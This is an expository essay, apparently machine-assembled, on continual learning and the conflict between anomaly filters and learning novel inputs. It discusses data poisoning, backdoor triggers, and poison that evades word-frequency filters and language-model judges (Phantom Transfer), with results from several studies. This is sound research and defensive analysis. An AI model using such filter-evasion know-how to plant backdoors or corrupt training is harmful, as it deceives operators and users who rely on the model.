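# Learning from new inputs while filtering out poisoned ones: the conflict in continual learning

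## The conflict between discarding outliers and learning new things

Continual learning is training that continues after a machine-learning model is deployed, with new inputs changing the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. It lets a model keep up with a changing world, but it also gives everyone who can send the model an input a little influence over its later behaviour, and some people use that influence to do damage. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language by talking with users, and Tay learned offensive statements from them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) counts this among the attacks of this type that have happened in practice. The usual defence is to discard inputs that look different from the data the operator already trusts. But inputs that contain something new also look different from that data, so this defence can also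 discard what continual learning is meant to teach the model.

For example, an assistant for pharmacists that keeps learning during use might receive a question about the dosage of a drug released last week under a newly coined name. The name doesn't appear in the operator's reference set, the body of text that represents normal use. The model splits the name into fragments, called tokens, and gives each one a tiny probability. A filter that measures how far a message departs from the reference set then gives this one a high score and discards it, even though the message is honest and contains the new drug name, which the model most needed to learn.

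### How an input reaches the weights

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains for lay readers that a language model is trained by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text, with its weights adjusted slightly each time to improve the predictions. In continual learning, the system collects these texts from users' messages, often together with their reactions to the replies. It computes an anomaly score for each message, which measures how much the message differs from the reference set. The system rejects messages that score above a fixed threshold and uses the rest to update the weights.

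A system commits an input when it lets that input change the stored weights. A sanitization filter is a rule that discards suspicious inputs or updates before the system commits them. Rejection affects only what the model learns, so the pharmacist still gets an answer when the filter discards a message, and has no way of noticing that it did.

A common score for text is log-perplexity, the model's average surprise per token:

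s = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Suppose the pharmacist's question has twelve tokens. The model gave each of the nine tokens in ordinary words a probability of one in four, and each of the three fragments of the new name one in a thousand. With natural logarithms, the question scores 2.77. The same question about an old drug, with all twelve tokens at one in four, scores 1.39. A filter with a threshold of 2.5 would accept the question about the old drug and reject the one about the new drug. It would also reject a question containing a nonsense word that an attacker had made up as a secret trigger, since the fragments of that word would be improbable too.

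The update itself, in its simplest form, is

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old; x)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the model's error on the input x, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for a small step size. After a few such steps on messages about the new drug, its name no longer surprises the model and s falls. If the filter takes its scores from the live model, then a handful of accepted messages may bring all later ones under the threshold. A filter that rejects the early messages goes on rejecting the rest.

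*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat system that computes this same score for every message but uses it in the opposite way, by not learning from the messages that surprise the model least. The system keeps the main model fixed and updates an adapter, a small set of extra weights, after each user turn. It uses the updated adapter to generate the next reply and discards it when the session ends.

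### Two errors, and who pays for each

Poison is an input that someone submits to make the trained model behave as they want. Because this definition depends on the submitter's purpose, some cases are hard to classify. Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning by the attacker's aim, which may be to make the model worse overall, to make it fail on a few chosen inputs, or to make it respond in a chosen way whenever a hidden trigger appears (a backdoor).

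The data that honest users produce can also change over time or differ between groups, which is called distribution shift. The new drug causes a shift over time. A clinic whose staff write in a dialect that is rare in the reference set differs from the other clinics all year round.

A filter that has to say yes or no to each input can therefore end up in four places.

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects |
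|---|---|---|
| Honest input | The model learns from it. | The model stays ignorant. The cost falls on the sender and on everyone with similar needs. |
| Poisoned input | The attacker gains influence. The cost falls on whoever later relies on the model, and on the operator's reputation. | The attack fails, and only the attacker loses. |

Two rates summarize the table. The false-positive rate is the share of honest inputs that the filter rejects, and the detection rate is the share of poisoned inputs that it rejects. Even a filter with a low false-positive rate can reject much of what is new to the model, because the rate is an average over all honest inputs and the filter does not reject them at random. If one honest message in a hundred contains something the model does not know, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% could in principle reject all of those messages and no other honest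 ones.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and if the score separates attacks from benign sessions poorly, no threshold works well. Feng and colleagues tried a filter that examines updates instead of messages, measuring how much each change to the adapter raises the probability of a fixed list of harmful replies. With a threshold taken from earlier work on a different setup, the filter flagged 80% of 100 attack sessions and 81% of 400 benign ones. They then raised the threshold until at most 10% of the benign sessions used for calibration exceeded it. On fresh sessions, the filter caught 6 of 50 attacks and flagged 6 of 200 benign sessions. With a 2% limit, it flagged nothing. A classifier that looks for harmful requests, whether familiar or not, did far better, flagging all 100 attack sequences before their last message. However, those attacks escalated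 step by step towards an openly harmful request, so the classifier had harmful content to detect.

Operators have reasons to filter strictly. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents would let 250 through if it received 5,000. The figure comes from training new models and may not apply to small updates to a model in use, but it suggests that even a few missed documents can do harm. Letting poison through is also a more visible error than discarding useful data. Newspapers covered Tay, but nobody reports on a fact that a model failed to learn, and the users who needed it may simply conclude that the product is bad at their kind of work.

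### Federated learning

Many measurements of how much filters harm honest users come from federated learning, in which clients such as phones or hospitals compute updates on their own data and a server combines them. The raw data stays with the clients, so a defence on the server has to work from the updates alone.

The simplest way to combine clients' updates is to average them, but a single client can badly distort an average. Suppose that four clients send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one weight, and a fifth sends 50. The mean is 10.8, while the median is 1.0. Robust aggregation means combining updates by a rule, such as the median, that limits the effect of outlying values. It usually deletes nothing outright, but it can suppress honest updates as a filter can, because the median would still be 1.0 if the fifth client were an honest hospital with unusual patients. The risk of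 that mistake depends on heterogeneity, written ζ², which is how much honest clients' updates differ from their average, usually measured as a mean squared distance. An outlier is probably an attacker or a fault when ζ² is small, but honest clients are outliers too when it is large.

### An early warning from intrusion detection

The problem predates language models. *Data Sanitization* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues at Columbia University, 2007) concerns detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alert at anything else. Such a detector has to train on recorded traffic, which may contain attacks. If it trains on an attack, it then treats that attack as normal.

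Their remedy relied on time. They cut 300 hours of traffic into slices of about three hours and trained a small detector on each slice. Every packet in a further 100 hours then went before all the small detectors, each of which voted 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal. The packet's score was the weighted share of abnormal votes:

SCORE(P) = (1/W) · Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(P)

where Lᵢ is the vote of detector i, wᵢ its weight and W the sum of the weights. Packets above a threshold were out, and the final detector trained on what remained. The reasoning was that a given attack tends to cluster in a short period, so that only a few of the small detectors will have learned to accept it. That is equally true of a piece of software that somebody installed last Tuesday. Cretu and colleagues knew this, and in fact set out to remove attacks and irregular honest traffic alike. They warned that the resulting detector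 might raise more false alarms, "since rare but legitimate events will be removed".

They tested the method on two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, with 100 more hours of traffic containing about 775,000 packets, 99 of them from real attacks. Without sanitization, neither detector caught any attack packets, because attacks had contaminated the training data of both. With it, Anagram caught all 99, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%. Payl caught 77%, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.84% to 6.64%, or about one legitimate packet in fifteen. These rates measure the finished detectors' errors on new traffic, not the filter's errors in selecting training data, and the experiment does not isolate how much of Payl's increase came from the missing rare events. The traffic also came from a single site. Still, the same sanitization increased Payl's false positives far more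 than Anagram's, so its drawbacks evidently depend on which detector is trained on the cleaned data.

Even Anagram flagged 0.10% of the honest traffic, and because attacks were so rare, that produced 776 false alerts, nearly eight for every attack packet caught. To deal with the remaining false alerts, Cretu and colleagues proposed sending every suspicious packet to a closely monitored copy of the server, which would process it and show whether it did harm. With the heaviest monitoring, that copy ran about 44 times slower. They calculated that the average request would take 3.9 times as long as normal with the sanitized Payl, compared with 1.4 times with the unsanitized one, and most of the delay would fall on honest users.

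### Which systems learned from their users in late 2026

How much this matters in practice depends on how many deployed models change their weights in response to users. As of December 2026, the best-documented case is Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how its autocomplete model learned from more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, -0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion is therefore positive only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. They called the approach unusual and said most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid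 labelers, and release a new model every few months.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a suite of tests, and releases the new version if the tests show no serious decline. An attacker would have to influence the model through the user reactions that determine the reward, and would be one user among many in a very large batch.

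Cursor's engineers also had trouble with a discarding rule unrelated to poisoning. At first they left out of training every example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Failures that ended in an invalid command therefore carried no penalty, and training pushed Composer towards issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by putting the invalid commands back in as negative examples.

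The large chat assistants learn from users more slowly. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version), ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI adds that if a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation can still be used for training. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), consumers likewise choose whether their Claude chats may help train future models. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default. With this kind of training, the pharmacist's question might take months to affect a model's weights, which delays learning but leaves time to examine the data.

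Updates after every message, which Feng and colleagues examined in November 2026, are at the research stage. Their adapter lasts for one session, so neither poison nor useful information, such as the name of the new drug, can reach other users' sessions through it.

Much of what companies now call learning or memory doesn't change a model's weights. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's memory tool consists of files that the model can read and rewrite between sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that this lets agents "learn from every session". Since April 2025, OpenAI has let ChatGPT compile memories from past chats in the background. A practical advantage of stored text is that a person can read, correct or delete it. It can also improve an agent's performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights and an external memory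 learned from corrections it received in use, and solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

So an operator could keep new information in text and never have to filter what goes into the weights. *RADE* (2026) recommends a compromise in which new information is first stored in memory, the operator watches how the system uses it, and only what proves stable is moved into the weights. But text can't always replace training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that edit prompts, compress context or change weights, and found that online reinforcement learning, which changes weights, adapted best when facts went out of date, though noisy rewards disrupted it. Stored text may also be used for training later. According to *Your Year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI may train on saved memories as well as chats if a user has left the relevant setting on, so a note about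 a new drug, or a planted falsehood, can stay in memory for months and still end up in the weights.

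## Novel, anomalous and poisoned data

A note about a new drug and a planted falsehood can enter a model's weights in the same way. An operator who wants the model to learn from the note but not the falsehood needs to know whether a message contains something the model could learn and what its sender intends. The operator uses an anomaly score as a proxy for both, although it measures only how unusual the message is.

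### Three properties

An input is novel if it contains information that the present model lacks and could learn, so the same message can stop being novel once the model has learned from it. An input is anomalous only relative to a reference set, and its status changes only when someone changes that set. Whether an input is poisoned depends on the aim of the person who submitted it, which may not be evident from the text.

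Researchers don't use the words "novelty" and "anomaly" consistently. In *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a zebra among horses is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) makes a similar distinction with dogs: a new breed is something the network could add to its knowledge, while an anomaly is unrelated to what it learned. But *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that when the unusual items belong to new categories, anomaly detection and novelty detection have the same formal definition. They can even share a benchmark, in which a detector learns one handwritten digit and has to pick out the other nine. In anomaly detection, people tend to treat the detected items as errors, fraud or attacks, whereas in novelty detection they keep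 them for further learning. The same output from the same algorithm can therefore be a reason to discard an input or to train on it.

*Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023) argues that most published anomaly detectors are really novelty detectors, since new users and rare queries are new but normal, and that a separate mechanism has to decide whether a new behaviour is bad. New inputs can also be harmful, as in food testing, where a previously unseen class of samples may be an adulterant that nobody has identified yet (*Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning*, 2019).

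The choice of reference set matters. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that scores Wikipedia edits for likely damage. Its models treated "ha" as an informal word because it is common in English-language vandalism, which turns up on most Wikipedias. But "ha" means "has" in Italian, and Italian volunteers noticed that the service was marking down correct edits. The engineers then removed "ha" from the Italian list of informal words but kept "hahaha".

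Novelty, anomaly and poison can occur in any combination, as these examples from the pharmacists' assistant show.

| | Honest sender | Hostile sender |
|---|---|---|
| Novel and anomalous | A question with the coined name of last week's drug | A nonsense word meant as a backdoor trigger |
| Novel, not anomalous | A changed dose limit, reported in plain words | A false dose limit, reported in plain words |
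| Anomalous, not novel | Prescribing shorthand that the model already knows but the reference set lacks | A familiar insult, repeated so that the model will start using it |
| Neither | A routine question about an old drug | Many accurate, familiar answers, chosen because they favour one manufacturer |

A strict filter rejects both messages in the top row but may accept both in the second. Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of an old drug from four grams to three, and a pharmacist reports this in twelve ordinary tokens. The model gives each of eleven tokens a probability of one in four and the new figure one in a thousand, which makes the figure as improbable as the fragments of the coined name. The message still scores 1.85, well under the threshold of 2.5, because log-perplexity is an average and only one token was surprising. The model can therefore learn the new limit,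 but it can learn a false one just as easily, since an invented figure of the same improbability also scores 1.85.

The hostile message in the bottom row is the hardest to object to because every answer is true and ordinary. The harm comes from the choice of answers.

### Does poison have to look unusual?

The case for sanitization assumes that poisoned data must look different from clean data to have much effect on what a model learns, so a defender who discards whatever looks too different is protected. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) states this assumption and then tests it. The assumption must be partly right, because training on poisoned inputs that matched honest ones in every statistical respect would be like training on more honest data. But the filter may not measure the difference that does the damage, and that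 difference may not be visible in any single input.

Koh and colleagues tested five detectors on classifiers that sort items into two classes. Two of the detectors measured an item's distance from the average of its class, either in all directions or only along the line between the two class averages. A third measured how badly a model trained on all the data fitted the item, which makes it the most similar of the five to log-perplexity. Of the other two, one measured how far an item lay outside the main directions in which the data varied, and the other measured its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour. With each detector, the defender discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class.

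The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 messages for the Enron spam dataset, which has 4,137 training emails. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative. These increases occurred with each of the five detectors in place. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, whose designers had mostly ignored defences, all failed against these detectors.

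The new poison got through partly because the detectors calculated what was normal from data that already contained it. An item with several near-copies is close to its neighbours, even if the whole group is far from everything else. The nearest-neighbour detector would therefore have trouble telling a cluster of poison from half a dozen pharmacists' questions about the same new drug. Poison may also fit the trained model well, because the model may have learned to fit it.

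If all the poison passes the filter, the filter discards only clean data, removing about one in twenty clean items in this set-up without providing any protection. Koh and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that an attacker might place poison so that the filter discards especially useful clean data.

These experiments are old and used linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a human reader could perhaps have spotted them.

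The assumption also held on some data. Koh and colleagues report a result for only one of the three attacks on images of handwritten ones and sevens, and that attack had no appreciable effect. This agrees with earlier work showing that two of the detectors limit the possible damage on those images. One suggested explanation is that an attack's success depends on the number of features and on how well the classes separate. Both text datasets had more features than training examples, while the digit images had far fewer features than examples, so filtering may be less effective on text.

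### Ordinary-looking poison in language models

Earlier poisoned data for language models often looked strange, containing odd trigger strings or openly harmful instructions. In 2025 experiments on subliminal learning, training a model on strings of numbers written by a model that favoured owls could make it favour owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families.

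In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a related effect that does carry over between model families. They instructed a model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, while writing short answers to general prompts, then removed every answer in which their checks found a trace of the target. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be brief. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a Reagan set from which they had also dropped 10% of the samples at random, and it named Reagan in 80% of its replies when asked to name its favourite. Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never named the target.

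They tried eleven defences, including the random removal. Two of them needed no knowledge of the attack: a filter that compares word frequencies with a reference set, and a language model that looks for suspicious themes and removes matching samples. The table gives the share of samples each one flagged.

| Dataset | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples with an older, visible backdoor trigger | 100% | 100% |
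| Four Phantom Transfer datasets | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Clean data | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Both filters worked perfectly on the older backdoor. On the new poison, the word-frequency filter's detection rate was only slightly above its false-positive rate, and the judge flagged a smaller share of the poison than of the clean data. Some of the samples the judge flagged in the Catholicism set were requests for random passwords.

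Telling the judge the target and the method raised its detection rate to at most 5.8%. It then flagged answers faintly associated with the target, such as one that contrasted humans with AI by calling humans "Soulful". Training GPT-4.1 on the remaining Reagan data still gave a rate of 64%. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered that rate to 60%, but it lowered the rate for Stalin from 33% to 8%. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison. It had to choose between clean data and four targets, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

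That slim advantage over guessing suggests that the poison differs from clean data in small ways spread over many answers. Draganov and colleagues think the cause may be subtle associations between wording and the target, though they have not identified them. The differences are hard to see in individual samples. When asked for the world's most famous painter, the model answered "Leonardo da Vinci", as an honest person would, in both the Catholicism set and the United Kingdom set, and the two answers differ only by a full stop.

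Another of their experiments found the reverse of what we would expect if an effect required a visible difference. They changed a model's internal activations to make it favour a target, and left in the answers that openly praised the target. Training on the resulting text mostly had less effect than training on the inconspicuous answers. They say they find the result confusing, and the comparison is not clean because the two datasets came from different methods.

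Filters can still catch some disguised poison if they have enough information. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks from 2025 that hide a code in harmless-looking answers. In each test, a judge given the codebook and a description of the attack removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. However, an operator would rarely have the codebook.

The main reason for caution in applying Phantom Transfer to continual learning is that the attack used so much poisoned data. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. One user among millions could not reach such a share. Other attacks need much less poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a single security researcher placed malicious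 text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. People miss ordinary-looking falsehoods too. A two-sentence Wikipedia article about an invented Aboriginal god, Jar'Edo Wens, stayed up for almost ten years before anyone spotted it.

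### Four hard cases

So far it has been clear who the attacker was. Often it isn't, or it's unclear whether "attacker" is the right word.

A pharmacist who trained abroad might sincerely tell the assistant that the maximum dose is four grams when the local limit is three. Training on that message does the same damage as training on a planted falsehood. Wikipedia's patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits, constantly deal with harmful edits made in good faith. Halfaker and Geiger learned from them that they wanted to respond very differently to vandals and to newcomers who had made a mistake, so ORES has one model for whether an edit is damaging and another for whether its author acted in good faith. The volunteers who labelled examples for these models saw the edit but no information about the editor, so their good-faith labels are guesses about intent based on content, and a vandal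 who writes like a confused newcomer might well pass as one.

If a saboteur sends the assistant the same sentence as the pharmacist, both copies change the model in the same way from the same starting weights, because an update depends on the text and the current weights but not on the author. A filter that scores only the text also gives both copies the same score.

Information about the sender can help distinguish an honest input from an identical poisoned one. For one edit, ORES estimated the probability of damage at 6.1% if the editor was registered and 8.8% if not. But this helps only to the extent that saboteurs are less likely to register than honest editors, and it counts against every honest editor who hasn't registered.

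An organised campaign of real users raises a different problem. To a filter, it may look like many accounts suddenly doing something similar, but so may a week in which every pharmacist asks about the new drug. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies how fans could promote songs by agreeing to reorder their playlists. It acknowledges that the technique is close to data poisoning, but requires that the altered playlists remain useful to their owners. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which also covers this work, one altered playlist has little effect, and even a successful campaign leaves other users' recommendations largely unchanged. By contrast, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) considers a group that tries to make a platform's recommendations worse in protest at one of its policies.

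Finally, poisoned data can turn out to be true. For example, someone with a grudge against a manufacturer might flood the assistant with an invented story that one of the company's tablets damages the liver. If the regulator withdraws the tablet two months later for that reason, a model that learned from the messages would have given better warnings in the meantime, but nobody could have known that when the filter had to decide.

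### Intent or effect

If intent defines poison, the lucky vandal's data counts as poison and the sincere pharmacist's does not, which matches how most people would judge the two. The fans are harder to classify. They submit data to make the trained model behave as they want, but so does any user who corrects the assistant hoping it will stop making a mistake. A definition based on intent therefore needs a rule about which aims are acceptable.

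Banerjee and Aarne offer a partial test when they define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". This would allow a user's open correction of a mistake but not a hidden backdoor. Whether the fans would pass depends on the platform's terms, which the platform itself writes. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) presents coordinated changes to data as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices. If users organise because they object to how a company designed its system, it seems odd to let that company's permission determine whether their data is poison.

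Even with a good rule, a filter would have to infer the sender's intent from indirect evidence. It can use signs of malice in the text, as the good-faith model does, or evidence from elsewhere, such as the account's history.

If an input's effect determines whether it is poison, the sender's motive is irrelevant. The pharmacist's error and the saboteur's copy of it are equally poisonous, the fans' playlists are barely poisonous, and the lucky vandal's messages are useful data. This definition fits what an operator cares about, but it requires the filter to predict how an input will change the model and judge whether the change is for the worse. A message may do almost nothing on its own and still contribute to harm alongside two hundred others.

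Measuring the effect also requires knowing which inputs to test. Cinà and colleagues distinguish attacks that disrupt a system's normal functioning from attacks that leave it intact and evade detection. An ordinary accuracy test may reveal the first kind, but a model with a backdoor that responds only to its trigger can pass. Similarly, Koh and colleagues note that when an attacker wants particular predictions to go wrong, the attacker chooses the test inputs, and the defender may not know what they are.

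Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly after training and had another model judge the replies. The judge found signs of poisoning in every evaluation of a model trained on the plain version of the poison, which the filters had missed, but it also raised suspicion in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The check did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

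Filters that judge an update by its effect on test scores can also reject correct new information. If last year's test has four grams as the correct maximum dose, an update that teaches the model the new limit of three grams will lower its score, and the filter will reject the update as harmful.

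## Surprise as a reason to learn and as a reason to reject

A filter that checks updates against last year's test answers treats disagreement with what the model already knows as a warning. Many learning methods treat the same disagreement as a reason to learn, because a model gains little from text it already predicts well. Filters and learners often measure this disagreement in the same way, so a system with both may discard the inputs its learner would have given the most weight.

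### A memory driven by surprise

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a long-term memory to a language model. The memory is a small neural network whose weights keep changing while the model reads. The model turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and trains the memory to produce the value when it receives the key. The memory's error on a token x is

ℓ(M; x) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

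where M is the memory, k the key and v the value. The gradient of this error is their measure of surprise. In the simplest version, the memory takes one step against the gradient for each token:

M_t = M_{t−1} − θ_t · ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

where θ_t is a step size. A token that the memory predicts well has a gradient near zero and leaves almost no trace, while a badly predicted one changes the memory a lot. Suppose the memory is a single weight of 1, the key is 1 and θ is 0.1. A value of 2 raises the weight by 0.2. A value of 11, where the error is ten times as large, raises it by 2.

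This simple rule can miss important information that follows a surprising moment, because the gradient may already have shrunk by then. Behrouz and colleagues therefore carry some surprise forward:

S_t = η_t · S_{t−1} − θ_t · ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) · M_{t−1} + S_t

The first term of S_t is past surprise and the second is momentary surprise. The factor η_t sets how quickly past surprise decays, and α_t sets how much of the old memory the model erases. All three factors depend on the current token, so the model can drop past surprise when the subject changes. In the example, with η at 0.5 and no erasing, the value of 11 adds 2 to the weight, and the next token adds another 1 even if the memory already predicts it perfectly. This carried-over surprise helps the model memorize a definition that follows the name of a new drug, but it would also help the model memorize a false claim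 that follows a nonsense word.

*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a post for general readers, gives the example of a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report. The high surprise marks the picture as "important or anomalous", so the memory prioritizes storing it. A sanitization filter would discard the picture because of the same high surprise.

Ordinary training works in a similar way. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nested Learning* that the gradient in plain gradient descent already measures surprise, so any model that learns this way changes more in response to larger errors. For next-word prediction, though, the effect levels off. The error signal for the correct token is one minus the probability the model gave it, so when that probability falls from 0.25 to 0.001, the signal rises only from 0.75 to 0.999. A designer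 who wants very surprising text to count for much more has to add an explicit weight.

Some later systems use surprise to decide whether to write to memory at all. In *AURA* (2026), a memory for robots, a small network receives the normalised prediction error, among other inputs, and determines at each moment whether to update the memory. Most moments are uninformative and leave the memory unchanged. AURA therefore discards familiar inputs, which a sanitization filter would keep.

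*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes an image classifier with a similar gate, which stored an example only if its surprise was high. This halved the number of stored examples without measurably reducing how well the classifier retained old classes. In a second system, a novelty detector flagged unfamiliar concepts so that a chat model would ask the user to explain them. A randomly chosen new concept got a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one about 97% of the time. The system stored the user's explanation and gave it priority over the model's own answers, so a user could correct the altitude of a landmark, for example, but could presumably also replace a correct altitude with a wrong one. The tests were small, but they suggest that detecting novelty can be fairly easy even when the system has no way to check what it learns.

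A surprise gate can also miss what it should store. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) tested a small language model that kept an exact copy of any token whose error was unusually high compared with recent tokens. The test hid a string of digits in a long story. When the digits came a tenth of the way in, the gate stored at most 1% of them, compared with 49% to 66% when they came halfway through the longer stories. Early in a text the memory has adapted to nothing yet, so every token is surprising and the digits don't stand out. Swamynathan suspects, but did not measure, the same bias in Titans, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the loss. A filter with a moving threshold might have similar trouble just after deployment, when it has little normal traffic to compare with.

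*It's All Connected* (2025), a successor to Titans, proposes a memory that limits how strongly it responds to surprise. It uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so beyond a chosen limit a larger error no longer produces a larger update. With a limit of 3, the error of 10 in the example above would count as 3, and the weight would rise by 0.6 instead of 2. This is meant to stop one-off oddities, such as typos, from distorting the memory. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead measures surprise over a window of recent tokens, so that the memory stores a passage and not just isolated words.

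Like the session adapter that Feng and colleagues studied, these memories are usually temporary. According to *ATLAS*, nothing typically carries over to a new, independent context once the system clears the memory. The memory may also learn little by itself. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans from its published description and found that the memory improved results on several tasks. But when they froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory on news articles, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes, then slowly declined.

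### Weighting messages by perplexity

The chat system that Feng and colleagues studied took its learning rule from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*. This method trains an adapter on the messages a deployed model receives, without any correct answers. It gives each message a weight that depends on its log-perplexity s:

w = λ · exp(s − τ) if s > τ, and w = 0 otherwise

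and multiplies the training loss by that weight. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and τ to 3, which corresponds to a model that is as uncertain at each token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. The rule has no upper limit. A message with a score of 8, which might well be gibberish, would get a weight of 14.8, ninety times that of a message with a score of 3.5.

They chose this rule after sorting messages by perplexity and training on different portions of them. High-perplexity messages helped more, and training on very low-perplexity ones could make the model worse. The method is meant for specialised vocabulary, dialects and slang, which an anomaly filter is likely to reject even though they are legitimate.

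It isn't obvious that training on questions should improve answers. To a first approximation, one training step on a question x changes the log-probability of an answer y by

η · ⟨∇ log P(x), ∇ log P(y | x)⟩

where η is the step size and the brackets measure how far the two gradients point in the same direction. If learning to predict the question moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable, the answer improves. Hu and colleagues checked 400 batches of matched questions and answers and found that this quantity was zero or positive in 98.75% of them. Nothing in the formula requires the answer to be true, so a message containing a false claim could make a matching false answer more probable in the same way.

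Their results support learning from users' messages more strongly than they support the weighting. On medical questions, Llama 3 8B's score for overlap with reference answers was 0.127 before training, 0.233 after training on all the messages, and 0.237 with the selection rule added. Across four subjects, the rule improved results by only 0.6% to 5.1% over training on everything. It skipped fewer than 5% of the 5,000 messages, so nearly all of them scored above 3.

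The rule was more selective when the model updated itself after every 100 messages. It used only 1,514 of the 5,000 because learning from earlier messages had made later ones less surprising to the model. The final scores were lower than with the original procedure in three of the four subjects.

### The band that a filter leaves

Suppose an operator places a filter in front of this learner and rejects every message that scores above 4.5.

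| Log-perplexity | Learner's weight | Filter's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | Accept | The model learns nothing from it. |
| 3.5 | 0.165 | Accept | The model learns a little. |
| 4.4 | 0.406 | Accept | The model learns more. |
| 5.0 | 0.739 | Reject | The filter discards what the learner weights most. |

The filter rejects only one message in four, but that message carries 56% of the total weight. The model can now learn only from messages that score between 3 and 4.5. Lowering the filter's threshold narrows this range, and at a threshold of 3 or below, every message that passes has a weight of zero. With the threshold of 2.5 from the earlier example, the pharmacists' assistant would keep accepting messages but learn nothing from them.

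The pharmacist's question about one new drug scored 2.77, so this learner would skip it even without a filter. Suppose the pharmacist asks instead whether two new drugs interact, in a question of the same length with three improbable fragments for each name. This question scores 4.15, which is inside the band, and the learner gives it a weight of 0.315. With three new drugs, the score rises to 5.53, and the learner would give the question a weight of 1.25, but the filter rejects it.

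Learning only from moderately surprising inputs may be a reasonable compromise. Corrupted files and random strings may score far above any useful message, and a few of them could dominate training under a rule with no upper limit. Hu and colleagues found some support for a lower limit. They tried thresholds from 2 to 6, and 3 worked best in three of the four subjects. But their rule has no upper limit, so they didn't test one, and the best value would depend on the model and on what its honest users write.

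Whether an input falls within the band is also weak evidence of the sender's intent. In the attacks that Feng and colleagues studied, the learner's threshold of 3 excluded at most 2% of the hostile messages. When they tested a perplexity-based detector on one model, it missed every attack that succeeded on that model.

### Why filters reject high loss

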